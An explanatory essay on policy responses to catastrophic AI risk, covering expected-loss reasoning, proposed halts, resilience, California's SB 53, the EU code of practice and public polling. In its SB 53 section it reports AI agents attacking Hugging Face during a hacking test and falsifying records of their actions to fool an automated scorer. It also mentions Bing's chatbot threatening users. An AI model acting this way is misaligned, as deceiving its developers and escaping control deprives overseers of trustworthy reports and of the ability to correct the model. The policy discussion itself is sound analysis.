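Acting now has the lowest expected loss if the chance of running out of time is 30%. If that chance is 10%, waiting becomes the best choice, with an expected loss of about 11. The two options have equal expected losses at about 19%. Two officials could agree on how likely and how bad the disaster is and still disagree about the rule, because one expects enough warning and the other doesn't. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement will be fast has a reason to act early even if they think disaster is unlikely.

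This kind of calculation breaks down when the possible loss is vast. Bostrom estimates that at least 10^16 people could still live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million would then save, on average,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 100 million lives

By this arithmetic, a government should prefer a measure with that tiny effect to one that would certainly save a million people. But no evidence could show whether the effect is one in 100 million, one in 100 billion or zero. An opponent could also suggest that the measure has an equally tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by provoking a war, and by the same arithmetic the government should then reject it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Carlsmith's argument avoids it, because a risk of 5% or 10% would justify a lot of caution for the sake of people alive today.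 Saying only that the risk is "not zero", as Musk has, does not avoid it, because the risk could still be tiny.

The example also left out any harm the rule itself might do. Suppose the rule has a 2% chance of costing another $1 trillion, perhaps because a less careful country takes the lead in AI. That adds $20 billion to the expected cost of acting now, for a total of $40 billion, and waiting becomes the better choice again. Since either option could end in disaster, "better safe than sorry" doesn't help governments choose between them.

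### Slow down or stop

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They think the first serious failure would kill everyone, so proof of the danger would come too late to act on.

Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar position more recently. His *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses bills that California legislators introduced on December 7, 2026. One would impose an outright moratorium. Another, SB 27, would limit the computing power companies can use for AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research. It might also cap model capabilities, with the government adjusting the limits over time. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but says he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement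 could be less than a year away.

Slowing AI down is hard. Halting only training would gain little time if research continued, as Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay suggests, and a law in one state would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Supporters of a halt also need to say what evidence would end it, since nobody can prove that an unbuilt system would be safe.

### Prepare for many kinds of harm

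A government can also try to make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this approach because it doesn't depend on any one forecast. For example, hospitals that can work for a week without their computers are better protected against a rogue AI, a criminal gang and an ordinary power cut.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, apply similar thinking to loss of control. They argue that nobody yet understands well enough which abilities and tendencies would lead an AI system to escape human control. People can still decide where to use a system, what tools to give it and what it may do with them. They recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, and preparing emergency plans in case that isn't enough. OpenAI could have followed this advice before the attack on Hugging Face without first knowing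 whether its agents were misaligned.

Resilience works best against disasters that leave people able to recover. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes extinction. Backup generators and emergency plans help with bounded loss of control but would do little after a strict one. Stix and colleagues also think society will almost certainly face a threat of losing control at some point, so these defences would have to hold indefinitely.

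### Does demanding evidence delay it?

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his explanation that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". It also quotes a paper in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

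Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that demanding it before acting can prevent it from being produced. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and can choose what to reveal. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart during launch.

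Industries can also use the demand for evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They point out that the Bommasani paper did not disclose that five of its authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect.

The comparison with tobacco shows that people can call for more evidence as a delaying tactic, but not that they are doing so with AI. By 1965 researchers had studied large numbers of smokers with lung cancer. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so a person with no financial interest in AI could reasonably ask for more evidence.

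Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules govern how developers do it, and often require them to record and disclose information, as nutrition labeling rules do. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules right away, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had fully adopted one.

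One objection is that this information could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only because the evidence persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Process rules also do much less harm than a halt if the danger turns out to be small. But they produce useful evidence only if they apply to the right events, which California soon found hard to arrange.

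### Turning a fear into a legal definition

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a narrower law than the one Newsom had vetoed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

A law can't tell companies to report anything that might destroy civilization, because nobody would know what to report. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) therefore defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a leading AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

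- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

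A court can check each part of this definition, which it couldn't do with "civilization destruction". But lawmakers had to choose the numbers, and an earlier version of the bill required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to a California Assembly analysis. Both thresholds are far below the scale of a great war or a pandemic, so a company could report a catastrophic risk under SB 53 without implying any danger to civilization. Still, researchers can learn only from events that happen, and a low threshold gives them more events to study.

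Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first major test of this rule. The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Reportable incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, causing death or injury | no, nobody was hurt |
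| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | no, the known damage was far below the threshold |
| Loss of control causes death or injury | no, nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | arguable |

The last row is arguable because the agents falsified records of their actions, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, and during a hacking test that OpenAI had not designed to provoke deception. LawAI, a legal research organization, considers it unclear whether the company had to report the attack, and notes that New York and Illinois use the same definition. State officials decided that the attack fell below the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told Mission Local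 that he believed his vetoed bill would have covered the attack.

So a law meant to produce evidence did not clearly require companies to report the most informative incident of the year. Even when companies do report, the public may learn little, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees the law protects. The protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage these dangers, which probably leaves out someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable.

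The attack still changed the politics. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

Newsom changed course too. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes process rules, such as mandatory independent testing and broader incident reporting. It also proposes substantive rules, such as letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a model and cap recursive self-improvement. None of these proposals is law yet. Newsom got some of the empirical evidence he had asked for two years earlier, and it came early enough to act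 on because the first serious incident was small, which a supporter of early action would call luck.

#### Loss of control in Europe

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the code requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four specified risks, including loss of control. The code defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so companies have to assess the risk before anyone is hurt.

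The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also puts much of the burden of proof on developers. Those who sign it accept that they will often need to use the best available safety methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Stix and colleagues point out that loss of control under the code need not be permanent, whereas Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The Hugging Face attack could count as a brief loss of control under the code, but not under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access and OpenAI later stopped the tests. Anyone who cites the attack as proof that people have already lost control of AI should say which definition they are using.

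The EU's reporting rules have much the same gap as California's. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that only one listed result, serious harm to property or the environment, might fit the Hugging Face attack.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

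Some critics think governments should deal with the harm AI already does before worrying about extinction. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even sincere warnings do harm if they make people care less about bias or false information.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact.

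Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could easily be chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

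One result does fit the objection. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

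Critics often worry more about institutions, though. A reader can be concerned about two things at once, but legislatures have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulators' attention.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, counts only harm from a single incident, so a chatbot that drove 60 people to injure themselves on 60 different days might never meet the threshold. But California also has laws on deepfakes, privacy and children's use of chatbots, so its interest in catastrophes hasn't kept it from legislating on present harms. Independent testing and incident reports could help with both kinds of danger, if lawmakers define incidents broadly enough.

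### What do the polls measure?

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

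These polls measure how worried people are, rather than how large the risk is. Most respondents have never tested a model or studied the arguments, and they have learned about AI largely from the same news reports and public warnings. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence, like agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru. "Concerned" also covers both someone who expects to die and someone who sees a remote possibility. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, while warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long. Because concern changes with the message and the danger of extinction does not, we can't use concern to measure the danger.

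The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how quickly opinions can move. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people heard Soares talk about his book for 13 minutes. A longer conversation followed, in which Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Of those attending, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 gave a higher estimate and six a lower one.

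People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Two people are far too few to show whether experts are harder to persuade.

The survey has other weaknesses. Half of the self-selected audience is missing from the comparison. Respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, and no comparison group heard a skeptic instead. Soares and Kestin, who ran the event, also wrote the study. It shows that an hour of discussion can change the opinions of a willing audience, but that change isn't evidence of how large the danger is.

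Respondents in the study also said whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, a question that used the wording of the 2023 statement. Before the event, 93% agreed. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of 1,001 American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. As with the statement's signatories, agreement doesn't show how many people expect extinction.

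Polls can still matter to a government deciding whether to act early. Scientists can help estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority over how much risk a country should accept in return for new medicines or higher incomes. That is partly for the public to decide, and a government that imposed a costly halt without public support might not be able to keep it in place. The polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress, but people who are asked about speed aren't told what they would have to give up.
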